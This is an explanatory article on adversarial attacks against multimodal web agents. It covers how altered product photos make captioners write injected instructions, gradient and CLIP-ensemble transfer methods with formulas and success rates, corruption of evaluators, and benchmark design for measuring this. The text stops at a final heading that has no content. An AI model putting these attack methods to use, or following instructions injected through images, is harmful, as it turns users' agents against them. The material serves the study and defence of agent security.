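# Attacks on captioners, text recognition and self-evaluation in multimodal AI agents

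## What parts does a multimodal agent have, and which of them see an attacker's image?

A multimodal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a website, a desktop or a phone by working from pictures of the screen as well as from text. The user types a request, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the request met. A large language model that accepts images chooses these actions. This is the *main model*, which research papers usually call the policy model. Many agents also have helpers, such as a small model that describes pictures in words, software that extracts written text, and another model that checks the result. An agent in which several models or programs pass their outputs to one another is a *compound agent*, and each model or program in it, including the main model, is a *component*.

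Any component that reads part of a web page also reads what other people have put there. For example, a seller who uploads a product photo supplies input to the component that describes photos. If the seller can alter the photo so that this component describes it falsely, the main model receives the false description as ordinary text and may act on it. Much of the central evidence on such attacks dates from 2024, when the main models were OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o. How far it applies to agents in 2026 depends partly on which components they still have.

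### One purchase, step by step

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 910 tasks on three self-hosted websites: a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. One task is to buy the cheapest red blanket in the shop's category for blankets and throws. The agent described here combines parts from different published systems.

The browser first gives the agent a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page's text, links and buttons made for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree lists prices and product names, but it doesn't show that a blanket is red unless the seller wrote that on the page.

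A *captioner* turns an image into a written description for the main model. Koh and colleagues ran one over every picture on the page and inserted each caption into the accessibility tree, where a web author would put alternative text. The captions raised the share of tasks that text-only GPT-4 solved from 7.25% to 12.75%. The captioner was BLIP-2, a small open model. Koh and colleagues found another open model, LLaVA, about equally useful, but chose BLIP-2 because it scored slightly higher, was smaller and needed less graphics memory.

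It is less obvious why a main model that can process images would need captions. Koh and colleagues also gave captions to GPT-4V alongside the screenshot, but their main results don't include GPT-4V without captions, so they don't show how much the captions helped. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* that developers commonly use captioners to improve an agent's performance. One plausible reason is that each photo on a page crowded with products takes up only a few pixels of the screenshot, while a captioner receives each picture separately.

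Wu and colleagues measure that performance by the *benign success rate*, the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the user's goal when nobody is attacking it. Their rates are higher than those of Koh and colleagues because they kept only the tasks that the best agent from VisualWebArena completed.

An agent can also do without a separate captioner through *self-captioning*, in which the main model writes the captions itself. This takes a separate call to a large model for every image, and 70% of the pages in the evaluations by Wu and colleagues had more than ten images. A small open captioner is cheaper and faster, so builders in 2024 chose that instead.

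An agent sometimes needs to read text inside an image, such as a size printed on a label. *Text recognition*, usually called OCR (optical character recognition), takes an image and returns the text it finds there. Koh and colleagues counted 17.1% of their tasks as requiring OCR, and their best agent solved 13.4% of those, compared with 16.9% of the rest.

OCR is often part of a larger component called a screen parser. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a parser built at Microsoft that combines three parts: a detector that draws boxes around clickable regions, an OCR module that finds text, and a version of BLIP-2 trained to describe icons. It returns a numbered list of screen elements and a copy of the screenshot marked with the same numbers. The parser was added because GPT-4V struggled to work out what every icon meant while also deciding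 what to do next. On 112 test items where GPT-4V had to pick the right box, adding the text and icon descriptions raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 93.8%.

The main model now has the request, the screenshot, the outline with its captions, the extracted text and a record of its earlier actions. It returns one action, such as a click on element 14. The page changes and the cycle repeats until the main model outputs a message that the blanket has been bought.

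An *evaluator* then judges whether the agent has done what the user asked. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their evaluator the user's request, the list of actions and, in most experiments, only the final screenshot, and it returned a verdict of success or failure. In one version, GPT-4V looked at the screenshot directly. In the other, the evaluator had its own captioner, which described the screenshot with OCR text as an additional input, and a language model without vision reasoned from the description. On WebArena, the benchmark from which VisualWebArena was developed, the captioner paired with GPT-4 matched the benchmark's own scoring in 82.1% of cases and GPT-4V alone in 80.6%.

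If the evaluator rejects the attempt, the agent can try again with a *reflection*, a written criticism that the main model reads before its second attempt. The loop comes from *Reflexion* (2023), which used separate models to act, score the attempt and write the criticism. In later web agents, the evaluator writes the criticism. Pan and colleagues reported a relative improvement of up to 29% for a GPT-4 agent that initially solved 15.6% of the tasks, which is a gain of between four and five percentage points.

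In other agents, the main model proposes several actions, a *value function* scores them, and a search procedure picks one by its score before the agent acts.

### What the attacker controls

Most of the later argument relies on Wu and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller or forum poster. The attacker can change only their own listing, and in the image version of the attack only one picture in it, the *trigger image*. They cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions, the weights of any model, other sellers' listings or the design of the site. The alteration has to be too faint for a person to notice. Wu and colleagues argue that image attacks deserve more attention than text attacks because an altered photo is harder to detect and easier to explain away. That seems right for a marketplace, where a moderator can spot a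 suspicious product description by reading it but would see nothing wrong with an altered photo of a blanket.

The captioner has the closest view of the trigger image because it receives the image by itself. The main model receives the resulting caption directly, along with a screenshot in which the image took up less than 5% of the pixels in tests by Wu and colleagues. OCR run on the screenshot also processes the image, but it returns something only where it finds lettering. An evaluator sees the image if it is on the final screen, or on any screen if the evaluator reviews the whole run. An evaluator that also reads the captions is exposed to the attack a second time. A value function that judges actions from the page has much the same exposure. A reflection contains only text, though the component that wrote it may have seen the image or read a false caption.

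Wu and colleagues divide attackers' goals into two types, illusioning and goal misdirection. Illusioning makes the agent misperceive a fact, such as the colour of the grey blanket, which it sees as red, or an item's price or number of reviews. The agent still tries to do what the user asked, but it acts on false information, and each step looks reasonable given the request. Goal misdirection makes the agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's. For example, it puts the seller's item in the basket whatever the user wanted, or leaves a comment that nobody asked for. The *attack success rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, of either type. Wu and colleagues measured it on VWA-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks they created.

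Goal misdirection usually works by *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The instructions can be visible text in a product description or a picture. The attacker can also alter the trigger image so that the captioner includes the instructions in its caption. This lets a seller who can upload only a picture pass text of their choice to the main model.

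The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the component. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which small change to each pixel makes the desired output more likely. In a *black-box* attack, the weights are secret, so the attacker must guess, or prepare the image on open models and hope that the effect carries over. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are black boxes to everyone outside OpenAI, whereas anyone can download BLIP-2. Wu and colleagues point out that components which preprocess the input are likely to be open models, because they often run on the user's side rather than on a company's servers. Builders who chose a small captioner in 2024 because it was economical therefore also gave attackers a white-box part inside an agent whose main model was closed.

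### Which parts the agents of 2025 and 2026 keep

In the agents that the large developers now document, one model handles most of the visual input. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* (autumn 2026 version) describes a loop in which Claude asks for a screenshot, receives the image itself and returns clicks and keystrokes. Claude can also zoom in on part of the screen. OpenAI documents a similar loop and recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the interface, though the model still receives the screenshots. Both companies also offer a browser tool that uses page content as well as screenshots. OpenAI's can read page text, and Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents one that adds the page's structure. Neither loop has a separate captioner between the product photo and the main model.

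Research agents have moved the same way. *EVIDENT* (2026) describes a web agent whose model receives the request, a screenshot, a textual observation and the action history at each step. It notes that a general vision-language model can describe images and perform OCR by itself. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, provides only screenshots in its main experiments, citing a recent trend towards this approach because accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. *Tactile* (2026) points to models such as UI-TARS, which handle perception and action end to end. None of these descriptions includes a separate photo captioner, which seems to be the 2024 component that large models have most clearly absorbed.

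When the main model absorbs these functions, the attacker's picture goes directly to it. In the commercial products, the attacker lacks that model's weights. Anthropic warns in its guide that instructions on web pages or inside images may override the user's, and it runs classifiers over screenshots and other tool results to flag likely prompt injections. Those classifiers are another component that receives the seller's photo.

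Other parts have survived, often in new roles:

- **Screen parsers.** *Coati* (2026), an Android agent, starts from the accessibility tree and turns to a fast model that parses the screenshot when the tree has too little in it. It runs OCR only on unlabelled elements that are not images, and the OCR result never overwrites the model's text. *CUA-Suite* (2026) still argues that models need external parsers, though for evidence it leans on OmniParser, a result about GPT-4V.
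- **Grounders.** These models turn a description of a button into a position on the screen. The planner in *DeskForge* (2026) names its targets in words and a separate grounder locates them. In the version of Agent S3 that *MacAgentBench* (2026) tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B does this work, OCR helps to select passages of text, and a separate module handles reflection.
- **OCR and document readers as tools.** In one run of StateAct, an agent from Salesforce that Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe, the main model called a PDF reader and an OCR program from its own code to match exam questions to past papers.

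Agent S3 uses the open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B as its grounder, so it still has a white-box part that processes the screen image. Unlike a captioner, which returns sentences, the grounder returns coordinates, so an attacker who corrupted it could presumably misplace a click but could not use it to pass a message to the main model.

The StateAct example also differs from the fixed pipeline of 2024 because the main model decides during the task whether to call an OCR program. The seller therefore cannot know in advance which components will process the photo. In the 2024 pipeline, the seller could count on BLIP-2 because it captioned every picture on every page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes similar hybrid designs, which call parsers or specialist grounders only when these improve the agent's control of the interface.

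Verifiers have changed the most. Coati checks each action during the task. StateAct has a "finish gate", an evaluator that gets the user's request and read access to the machine, but not the main model's account of what it did. It inspects saved files and application data instead of judging a final screenshot, so a doctored photo has no obvious way to reach it. The gate is much better at checking that the work exists than that it is right. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because their values were wrong in ways it could not work out independently. Those were ordinary reasoning errors with no attacker involved, but a purchase based on a false belief about a blanket's colour would look much the same to such a gate, because the order would be complete and properly saved even though it was for the wrong item.

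## How is an attack on one part traced through the whole agent?

If an agent sent to buy a red blanket buys a grey one whose seller altered its photo, the purchase alone doesn't show which component went wrong. The captioner may have called the blanket red, the main model may have misread the screenshot, or the agent may have made the kind of mistake it makes without an attack. Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) use VWA-Adv to measure how often an attack succeeds against the whole agent, and their Agent Robustness Evaluation framework to trace the attack from one component to the next.

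### The tasks in VWA-Adv

The 200 tasks take place on VisualWebArena's three sites. Each task has a user goal from the original benchmark, a trigger, an attacker's goal, a script that checks whether that goal was met, and a starting page. The trigger is an image or text, depending on which the attacker can alter.

To make attack tasks, Wu and colleagues drew tasks from VisualWebArena and kept those that the benchmark's best agent completed. For each one, they randomly picked an image or piece of text that the agent had encountered and used a template to write an attacker's goal for it. The illusioning templates change facts such as a used car's mileage or the seller's email address. The templates for goal misdirection include upvoting a post, telling the user that an item is no longer available, and offering a higher price when the user wanted to offer a lower one.

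The script receives the final state of the site and, where the task needs it, the agent's answer to the user. It returns 1 if the agent achieved the attacker's goal and 0 if not. The user's goal and the attacker's have different success criteria, so a correct purchase can't count as a successful attack. Scoring the whole run is somewhat stricter than scoring single steps. With Claude 3 Opus as the main model and an attacked captioner, illusioning succeeded 70% of the time when scored by step and 58% when scored by whole run. For GPT-4V, the gap was only four percentage points.

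Because of this filter, GPT-4V with a captioner solved 82% of the selected tasks when there was no attack, whereas the best agent in the original VisualWebArena study solved about 16% of all 910 tasks. The filter exists because attacks on tasks the agent can't do are hard to interpret. If an agent can't buy any blanket, its failure to buy the grey one doesn't show that it resisted the seller's attack. This matters especially for illusioning, which works only if the agent carries out the user's request. The attack success rates therefore apply only to tasks within the agent's ability, not to everything a user might ask.

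The filter also relied on one agent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, each with a captioner, solved only 62% and 61% of the selected tasks without an attack, so some of the attacks on them may have failed because the agent got stuck. Later studies filter tasks more carefully. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, kept a task only if the clean run succeeded and the agent chose something other than the attacker's item. Every attack success they record is therefore a change in the agent's choice, whereas VWA-Adv ensures this at most for the agent used to filter the tasks.

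The starting page matters just as much, because agents take different routes through a site and one that never opens the seller's page would count as having resisted the attack. Wu and colleagues therefore begin each run where the trigger is, instead of on the homepage. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often phone agents miss an attack this way. When a security researcher chose fixed places for the attacker's text or dialog box, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached it in 13.3% of tasks. For GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model, the figure was 22.9%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to its weaker navigation. A benchmark with fixed injection points would thus have made the small model look more resistant because it reached the attack less often. When Jin and colleagues chose the place from each agent's own recorded route, the misses fell to between 3.6%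 and 6.0%. The remaining misses occurred partly because the same agent can take a different route each time it runs the same task.

Starting the test at the trigger makes agents easier to compare, but the attack success rate then leaves out the chance that an agent reaches the seller's page. Suppose that 30% of the agents shopping for a blanket reach the page and the attack works on 60% of those. The attack then works on 18% of all the shopping agents, while a test that starts on the page would give 60%. The gap is smaller for a listing at the top of a popular category, because most agents shopping in that category will reach it.

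A real seller doesn't know what the user will ask for, so Wu and colleagues took trigger images that had already worked through the captioner and retested them from the same starting page with a different user goal. The attack worked again in 67% to 87% of cases, depending on the main model.

### The agent as a graph

The Agent Robustness Evaluation framework represents the agent as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. One point stands for the environment, meaning everything the agent observes, another for the end of the run, and each of the others for a component. An arrow, called an edge, runs from one component to another if the second takes the first's output as input.

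The graph of the simplest agent is a single line from the environment to the main model and then to the end. In an agent with a captioner, the environment connects to both the captioner and the main model, and the captioner also connects to the main model. The seller's photo therefore reaches the main model both directly and through the captioner. In an agent that retries after a reflection, the main model appears twice, once for each attempt, with the evaluator in between. The evaluator reads the whole first attempt, and its verdict leads either to the end of the run or to the second attempt.

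Wu and colleagues then assign a number to whatever passes along an edge. The *adversarial influence* of an output is the highest attack success rate that could follow from it if the attacker corrupts nothing further downstream. "Highest" here covers every possible set of later components, including a main model that obeys each word of a caption, so the number doesn't depend on which main model the agent actually has. In a given run, an output scores either 1 or 0:

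| What passes along the edge | When its adversarial influence is 1 |
|---|---|
| An observation | It comes from the part of the site that the attacker can alter |
| A caption | A main model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| A reflection | A main model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| An action | It leads to the attacker's goal |
| Nothing, because the step did not run | Never; the value is always 0 |

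The same edge carries different outputs in different runs. Its *edge weight* is the expected value, or average, of their adversarial influence:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from p_e

Here e is the edge, c is an output passed along it, AdvIn(c) is that output's adversarial influence, and p_e is the distribution of outputs after the upstream attack.

Wu and colleagues give an example with a captioner. The edge into the captioner has a weight of 1 because the photo came from the seller. In 80% of runs, the caption includes an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, so the edge from the captioner to the main model has a weight of 0.8. The main model follows such captions half the time. As a result, 40% of all runs produce actions that lead to the attacker's goal, and the edge leaving the main model has a weight of 0.4. Each drop in weight along this route shows how much of the attack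 a component stopped.

A weight depends only on what is upstream, so a builder who replaces the main model can keep the captioner's 0.8 and remeasure only the second number. This saves money when each run requires many calls to a commercial model.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also treats the agent as a graph. The tester inserts malicious text directly on the edge between retrieval and the component that summarises the results, rather than altering a document until it gets past the retrieval system, and then watches what happens downstream. In the blanket example, this would mean typing the false caption by hand and counting how often the main model follows it. With Wu and colleagues' figures, it would do so half the time, however good the captioner was. Multiplying that by 0.8 recovers the 0.4, provided that the typed captions are as persuasive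 as those from a real attack.

### What happens when the builder adds a component

Suppose the builder now adds an evaluator to the agent in the example, which accepts 40 of the 100 first attempts and sends the other 60 back for a second attempt. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Of the 100 first attempts, 40 achieved the attacker's goal. If the attacker can't reach the evaluator, the evaluator might accept 10 of those 40 and 30 of the others. If second attempts achieve the attacker's goal at the same rate as first attempts, 24 of the 60 will do so. Adding the 10 accepted earlier gives a total of 34, down from 40 without the evaluator.

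If the attacker does corrupt the evaluator, the evaluator might accept all 40 hijacked attempts and reject the other 60. The agent then retries those 60 and sees the seller's photo again. Another 24 are hijacked, which raises the total to 64. The attacker doesn't need a persuasive reflection for this, because the biased evaluator makes the agent try again whenever the attack fails.

The edge from the environment to the second attempt has the same weight in both cases because the evaluator accepted 40 attempts in each. Those 40 of the 100 runs have no second attempt, and a step that doesn't run can't contribute to the attack, so they count as 0 and the edge's weight can't exceed 0.6. The edge leaving the second attempt also has the same weight in both cases, 0.24, because 24 of the 100 runs reach the attacker's goal that way. The cases differ in how many hijacked first attempts the evaluator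 accepted, 10 in the first case and 40 in the second.

Whether a new component protects the agent depends largely on its inputs. A component that receives information only from the trusted part of the site will usually block some of the attack and lower the weight, but one that receives the seller's photo adds an edge of weight 1 to the graph, giving the attacker another point to attack. In 2024, Wu and colleagues observed both effects with an evaluator, which cut attack success by a relative 23% when the attacker left it alone but increased attack success when it was corrupted.

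### How far the weights can be trusted

An edge weight is a worst case, so it can be far from what a particular agent does. The captioner's edge would still have a weight of 0.8 if the main model ignored every caption. In the 2024 tests, goal misdirection through the captioner succeeded 57% of the time with GPT-4V and 11% with GPT-4o. The difference comes entirely from what happens after the captioner. The weight helps identify which component to worry about, but it doesn't predict how often an attack on a given agent will succeed.

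The bound also applies to only one route. The main model in the example still receives the screenshot, along an edge whose weight is 1, and an attacker who also deceived it through the screenshot could push the final rate above what the captions alone allow. Any observation from the seller's part of the site gets a weight of 1 by definition, however effective the alteration is. The later weights, on captions and actions, must be measured by experiment.

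Scoring every output as 0 or 1 assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning the same action always has the same result. This is reasonable for the sites where Wu and colleagues ran their tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes them as working clones of real platforms that a tester can reset to exactly the same state, with an interface and data that stay fixed from task to task. On a live shop, stock sells out and listings move, so an action that leads to the attacker's goal today may not do so tomorrow. The definition allows values between 0 and 1 in that case, but estimating them would require repeated runs.

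Han and colleagues adapted the attack from VWA-Adv to web agents that have no separate captioner, aiming it at the main model's written reasoning instead. It succeeded in 8% to 20% of cases on the page layout used to prepare the image, but in at most 5.5% after the listings moved or the neighbouring items changed. An attack on a captioner would probably lose less, because the captioner receives the photo by itself wherever it sits on the page. Moving listings around is also not much of a defence against the attack that Han and colleagues designed for changing pages, which lost no more than about eight percentage points in the same test.

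A weight reflects only the attacks somebody tried, which is a more serious limitation. It is an upper bound on what can follow from the outputs in the experiment, but a better attack would produce worse outputs and a higher weight. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the risk. They also worded their text attacks to work well on GPT-4V, so another model may score lower partly because the wording suits it less.

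Han and colleagues compared their attack with the one from VWA-Adv on an agent in VisualWebArena's shop that used CogVLM, an open model, as its main model and BLIP-2 for captions. With the same limit on how far each pixel could change, the VWA-Adv attack made the agent click on the attacker's item in about 9% of cases, while theirs did so in about 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, since the stronger attack used the main model's weights, which an attacker facing GPT-4V would not have had. But someone who had tried only the weaker attack could easily have concluded that this agent was fairly safe.

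The same thing happens with a closed main model from 2026. Jin and colleagues tested their phone agents with injected text and fake dialog boxes, varying the content but not where it was injected. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, templates from existing benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% of cases, while content that their system revised after watching the agent's response succeeded in 85.1%. Part of that gap arises because the system could revise its content up to 15 times per task. Another automated method with the same limit reached 56.6%. No later work appears to have recalculated the edge weights with attacks of this kind, or for agents built on the main models of 2026.

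This affects how much credit a protective component deserves. If a filter lowers a weight from 0.8 to 0.1 against an attack designed before the filter existed, an attacker who knows about the filter may be able to raise it again. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested 10 defences for computer-use agents and 11 for browser agents, and found that they remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them. Attacks that succeeded on one agent also worked on others without further tuning.

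## How is an image altered so that a captioner writes the attacker's text?

How informative an edge weight is depends on the attack used to measure it. Wu and colleagues attacked images in two ways. The captioner attack uses the captioner's model weights to alter an image so that the captioner writes the attacker's chosen text, often word for word. The CLIP attack is for agents whose models are all closed, and it uses open models to alter the image. It can change what the image seems to show, but it gives the attacker much less control over the wording.

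### The captioner attack

Suppose the seller of a grey blanket wants the captioner to describe it as red. The captioner is BLIP-2, so the seller can download it and test as many altered photos on it as they like before uploading one.

BLIP-2 writes a caption one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The seller can therefore calculate how likely BLIP-2 is to write any text at all, including one that it would never write about this photo. The attack looks for the small change to the photo that makes the chosen text most likely:

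max over δ of log π(z | x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photo as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The list δ holds the change to each number, so x + δ is the altered photo. The attacker's text is z, the captioner is π, and π(z | x + δ) is the probability that the captioner writes z when it receives the altered photo. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change in δ, up or down, and ε is the limit on it. Wu and colleagues set ε to 16/256, so no colour value can move by more than 16 of its 256 brightness levels. They describe this as a common standard for changes that people won't notice.

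The logarithm is there because the probability of a whole text is a product. It is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum with one term per token:

log π(z | x + δ) = Σₜ log π(zₜ | x + δ, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, used the same sum in what they believed was the first attack of this kind on an image captioner. Suppose, with invented figures, that the captioner gives the words "a", "red" and "blanket" probabilities of 0.9, 0.002 and 0.8 for the unaltered photo. The probability of the whole text is then about 0.0014, with a natural logarithm of −6.5, and it is this low almost entirely because "red" is so unlikely. If altering the photo raises the probability of "red" to 0.95, the text's probability rises to 0.68 and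 its logarithm to −0.4.

To find such a photo, the attacker calculates a gradient. For each colour value, this gives how fast the logarithm would rise or fall if that value became slightly brighter. The calculation runs backwards from the caption, through the captioner's language model and its image encoder, to the pixels, which is why the attacker needs the weights. *Projected gradient descent* then changes all the colour values at once. In its usual form, each step is

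δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

where g is the gradient, sign(g) keeps only its direction for each colour value, and α is the size of the step. The clip operation, or projection, pulls back any change that has gone past the limit ε. The attacker calculates a new gradient for the new photo and repeats the step many times. (The method is called descent because programs usually minimise the negative of the logarithm, which comes to the same thing.)

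A high probability for the attacker's text doesn't guarantee that the captioner will write it. Each term in the sum assumes that the earlier tokens of that text are already in place, but when the captioner writes unaided, one wrong token near the start can change the rest of the caption. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the image whose actual caption had the smallest edit distance from the target, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. An image file also stores only whole brightness levels, so an attack that depends on fractions of a level would be lost on saving. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) rounds its finished images to whole levels for this reason.

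In the 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, 92% of the attacked captions contained the attacker's text. More recent work doesn't suggest that the attack has become harder on an unprotected open model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacked LLaVA with its original image encoder and reached success rates close to 100% for target captions. Versions with hardened encoders resisted the attack to varying degrees.

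The effect of the usual 16-level limit depends on the model. Han and colleagues, whose attack uses the weights of a web agent's main model rather than a captioner, succeeded in 73% of cases on average with a limit of 8 levels, 94% with 16 and 99% with 32. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, needed only 4 levels to make an older open model, OpenFlamingo, write their target sentence every time.

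The attacker normally has to repeat the whole search for each photo. *CaptionFool* (2026) aims for a single change that makes a captioner write the same text for any photo it is added to. It sums the same kind of loss over a small set of reference photos and confines the change to a few patches of the image. If such a change worked, a seller with thousands of listings would need to compute it only once.

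### Why the text need not resemble a caption

The captioners of the 2010s could hardly have produced an order to upvote a post, which, unlike a false colour, does not belong in an ordinary caption. Chen and colleagues noted that their captioner could write only the kinds of sentence found in its training captions, and could not form a passive sentence if it had never seen one. As targets, they used captions that the model had written for other photos, and they got an exact match for 95.8% of them. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) tried less usual targets in a small test on three captioners of that generation. Only one could be made to write passive sentences, and none produced a relative clause.

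Those captioners were trained to generate text from captions alone. BLIP-2 and LLaVA instead join an image encoder to a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. This language model can generate commands, prices and email addresses. It is very unlikely to do so when given a photo of a blanket, so the attack only has to alter the photo enough to make such text likely.

The image encoder turns the photo into vectors, lists of numbers that the language model receives alongside the vectors for ordinary words. Changing the photo is a little like changing part of the prompt, but the attacker can adjust the vectors far more finely than by choosing different words. Bailey and colleagues used altered images to make LLaVA repeat a fixed string exactly. Success rates reached 100%, but not under their tightest limit on how much each pixel could change. They also made LLaVA copy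 the user's input into a command for sending an email.

Bailey and colleagues optimised each image over a large set of user requests so that it would also work with requests outside that set. An attack on a captioner probably doesn't need this step, because the captioner usually gets the same short instruction with every picture, or none, and the user's request goes to the main model.

Wu and colleagues print twelve of their target texts, and BLIP-2 reproduced eleven of them exactly. The longest is more than a hundred words and tells the agent to upvote a post before doing anything else, with examples of how to fit this around the user's task. The one failure was a shorter instruction to leave a comment. The twelve texts aren't a random sample, so eleven out of twelve isn't a success rate, but they show that an altered photo can make a captioner write a long, specific instruction.

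*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) suggests that an invisible change to an image can dictate so much text because of the number of values the attacker controls compared with the number of possible outputs. Fort directly altered the internal vectors of text-only language models and found that controlling a single token's vector was enough to dictate up to about 100 following tokens. Across models of very different sizes, fixing one bit of the output took between 16 and 25 bits of control over the input.

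A text of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, amounts to about 1,600 bits, so at Fort's least favourable rate an attacker would need about 40,000 bits of control over a photo to produce it. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each can move up or down by as many as 16 levels, the attacker controls roughly 750,000 bits, almost twenty times the number needed. This estimate is rough, because Fort didn't work with photos and an image encoder passes on only some of the information in the pixels, but it makes the hundred-word caption less surprising.

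Longer texts are still harder to force, so a seller who needs the caption to give only a false colour has an easier task than one who wants to dictate a paragraph. Han and colleagues first tried to dictate a web agent's whole output, including its reasoning. When they targeted only the command that the agent would carry out, the average target shrank from 88 tokens to 9.5, and average success rose from 70% to 92%.

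### The CLIP attack

The seller can't calculate a gradient through a closed model such as GPT-4V, so Wu and colleagues calculated it through CLIP. They adapted an earlier attack on closed models, meant only to cause errors, to produce a chosen description.

CLIP is a pair of open encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. OpenAI trained the two together on photos and their captions, so that a photo of a red blanket and the words "a red blanket" receive similar embeddings. Many multimodal models, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, process images with a CLIP encoder or a close relative, so an alteration the seller develops against CLIP may also work on them.

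The attack maximises a different quantity from the captioner attack, under the same limit on the change to each colour value:

max over δ of Σᵢ [cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The attacker's description is again z. The negative text, z⁻, describes what the attacker wants the photo to stop looking like, which is usually what it really shows. For the blanket, z would be "a red blanket" and z⁻ "a grey blanket". The first term pulls the photo's embedding towards the false description, and the second pushes it away from the true one. Since both descriptions mention a blanket, much of what they share should cancel out, leaving the colour as the main thing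 to change.

The sum covers four CLIP models that differ in model size, patch size and input resolution. A change to the image that raises the total has to work reasonably well on several of them.

An embedding captures roughly what a picture shows but doesn't determine the wording of a sentence, so the targets Wu and colleagues list for this attack are short descriptions of an object, a colour or the number of people in a scene. In their comparison of three main models, they report CLIP attack results for illusioning but not for goal misdirection.

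An earlier group tried to move an image's embedding so close to that of a written prompt that a model would treat the picture as the prompt. This didn't work, as Bailey and colleagues confirmed informally, because of the modality gap, the tendency of images and texts to occupy separate regions of the embedding space. The CLIP attack doesn't have to close this gap, since the photo can stay far from both descriptions as long as it ends up nearer to the false one.

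### What makes the change carry over to a closed model

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the attack by removing them one at a time and counting how often GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the attacker's description:

| Version of the attack (GPT-4V, 2024) | Targeted captions |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 71% |
| Without the negative text | 46% |
| Only ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 31% |
| Only ViT-B/16 | 23% |
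| Only ViT-L/14 | 20% |
| Only ViT-B/32 | 9% |

In a separate test, where GPT-4o wrote the captions for an agent, the attack made 38% of them adversarial.

The best single encoder reached less than half the rate of all four together. The negative text also matters a lot, presumably because a photo can move closer to "a red blanket" while still looking grey enough for GPT-4V to name the true colour.

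The attack also worked better when Wu and colleagues calculated the changes on a small, 180-pixel version of the photo than on a larger one. The resolution at which GPT-4V later received the finished image had little effect.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A square photo 180 pixels wide has 97,200 colour values to adjust, and one 720 pixels wide has sixteen times as many. With more values to adjust, the search can find changes that exploit quirks of these four encoders and don't affect any other model. At low resolution there are fewer such changes, so the ones that raise the score are more likely to affect features that GPT-4V also uses. The results for single encoders fit this explanation, since a change that only has to work on one model can exploit that model's quirks.

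Another possible explanation is that changes calculated on a small photo are coarser, and different encoders may respond similarly to coarse patterns, however many values the attacker can adjust. Limiting the number of adjustable values without making the pattern coarser could separate the two explanations. If the cause is overfitting in the strict sense, the high-resolution photos should also deceive the four CLIP models at least as well as the low-resolution ones do, but deceive GPT-4V less often.

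Later work supports using several models at once. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks that get agents to ignore price limits, prepared images on open multimodal models and tried them on GPT-4o. The success rate was 13% or 16% with one model, 41% with two, and only 45% with four. The figures are rounded and the paper presents them as descriptive, so the jump from one model to two is more trustworthy than the exact values. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses three CLIP models, and its central technique likewise doesn't bring the same improvement with only one. The method is meant for natural photos, not screenshots full of text, so it suits a product photo better than a whole page.

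*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* also found that its attack works better on encoders that resemble CLIP. In a preliminary test, it succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. An attack can apparently overfit to a family of encoders as well as to one model. If the developers of closed models have moved away from CLIP-like encoders, the 71% measured on GPT-4V may be too high for their current models. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published the same ablations for the closed models that agents use.

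### Attacking only the vision encoder

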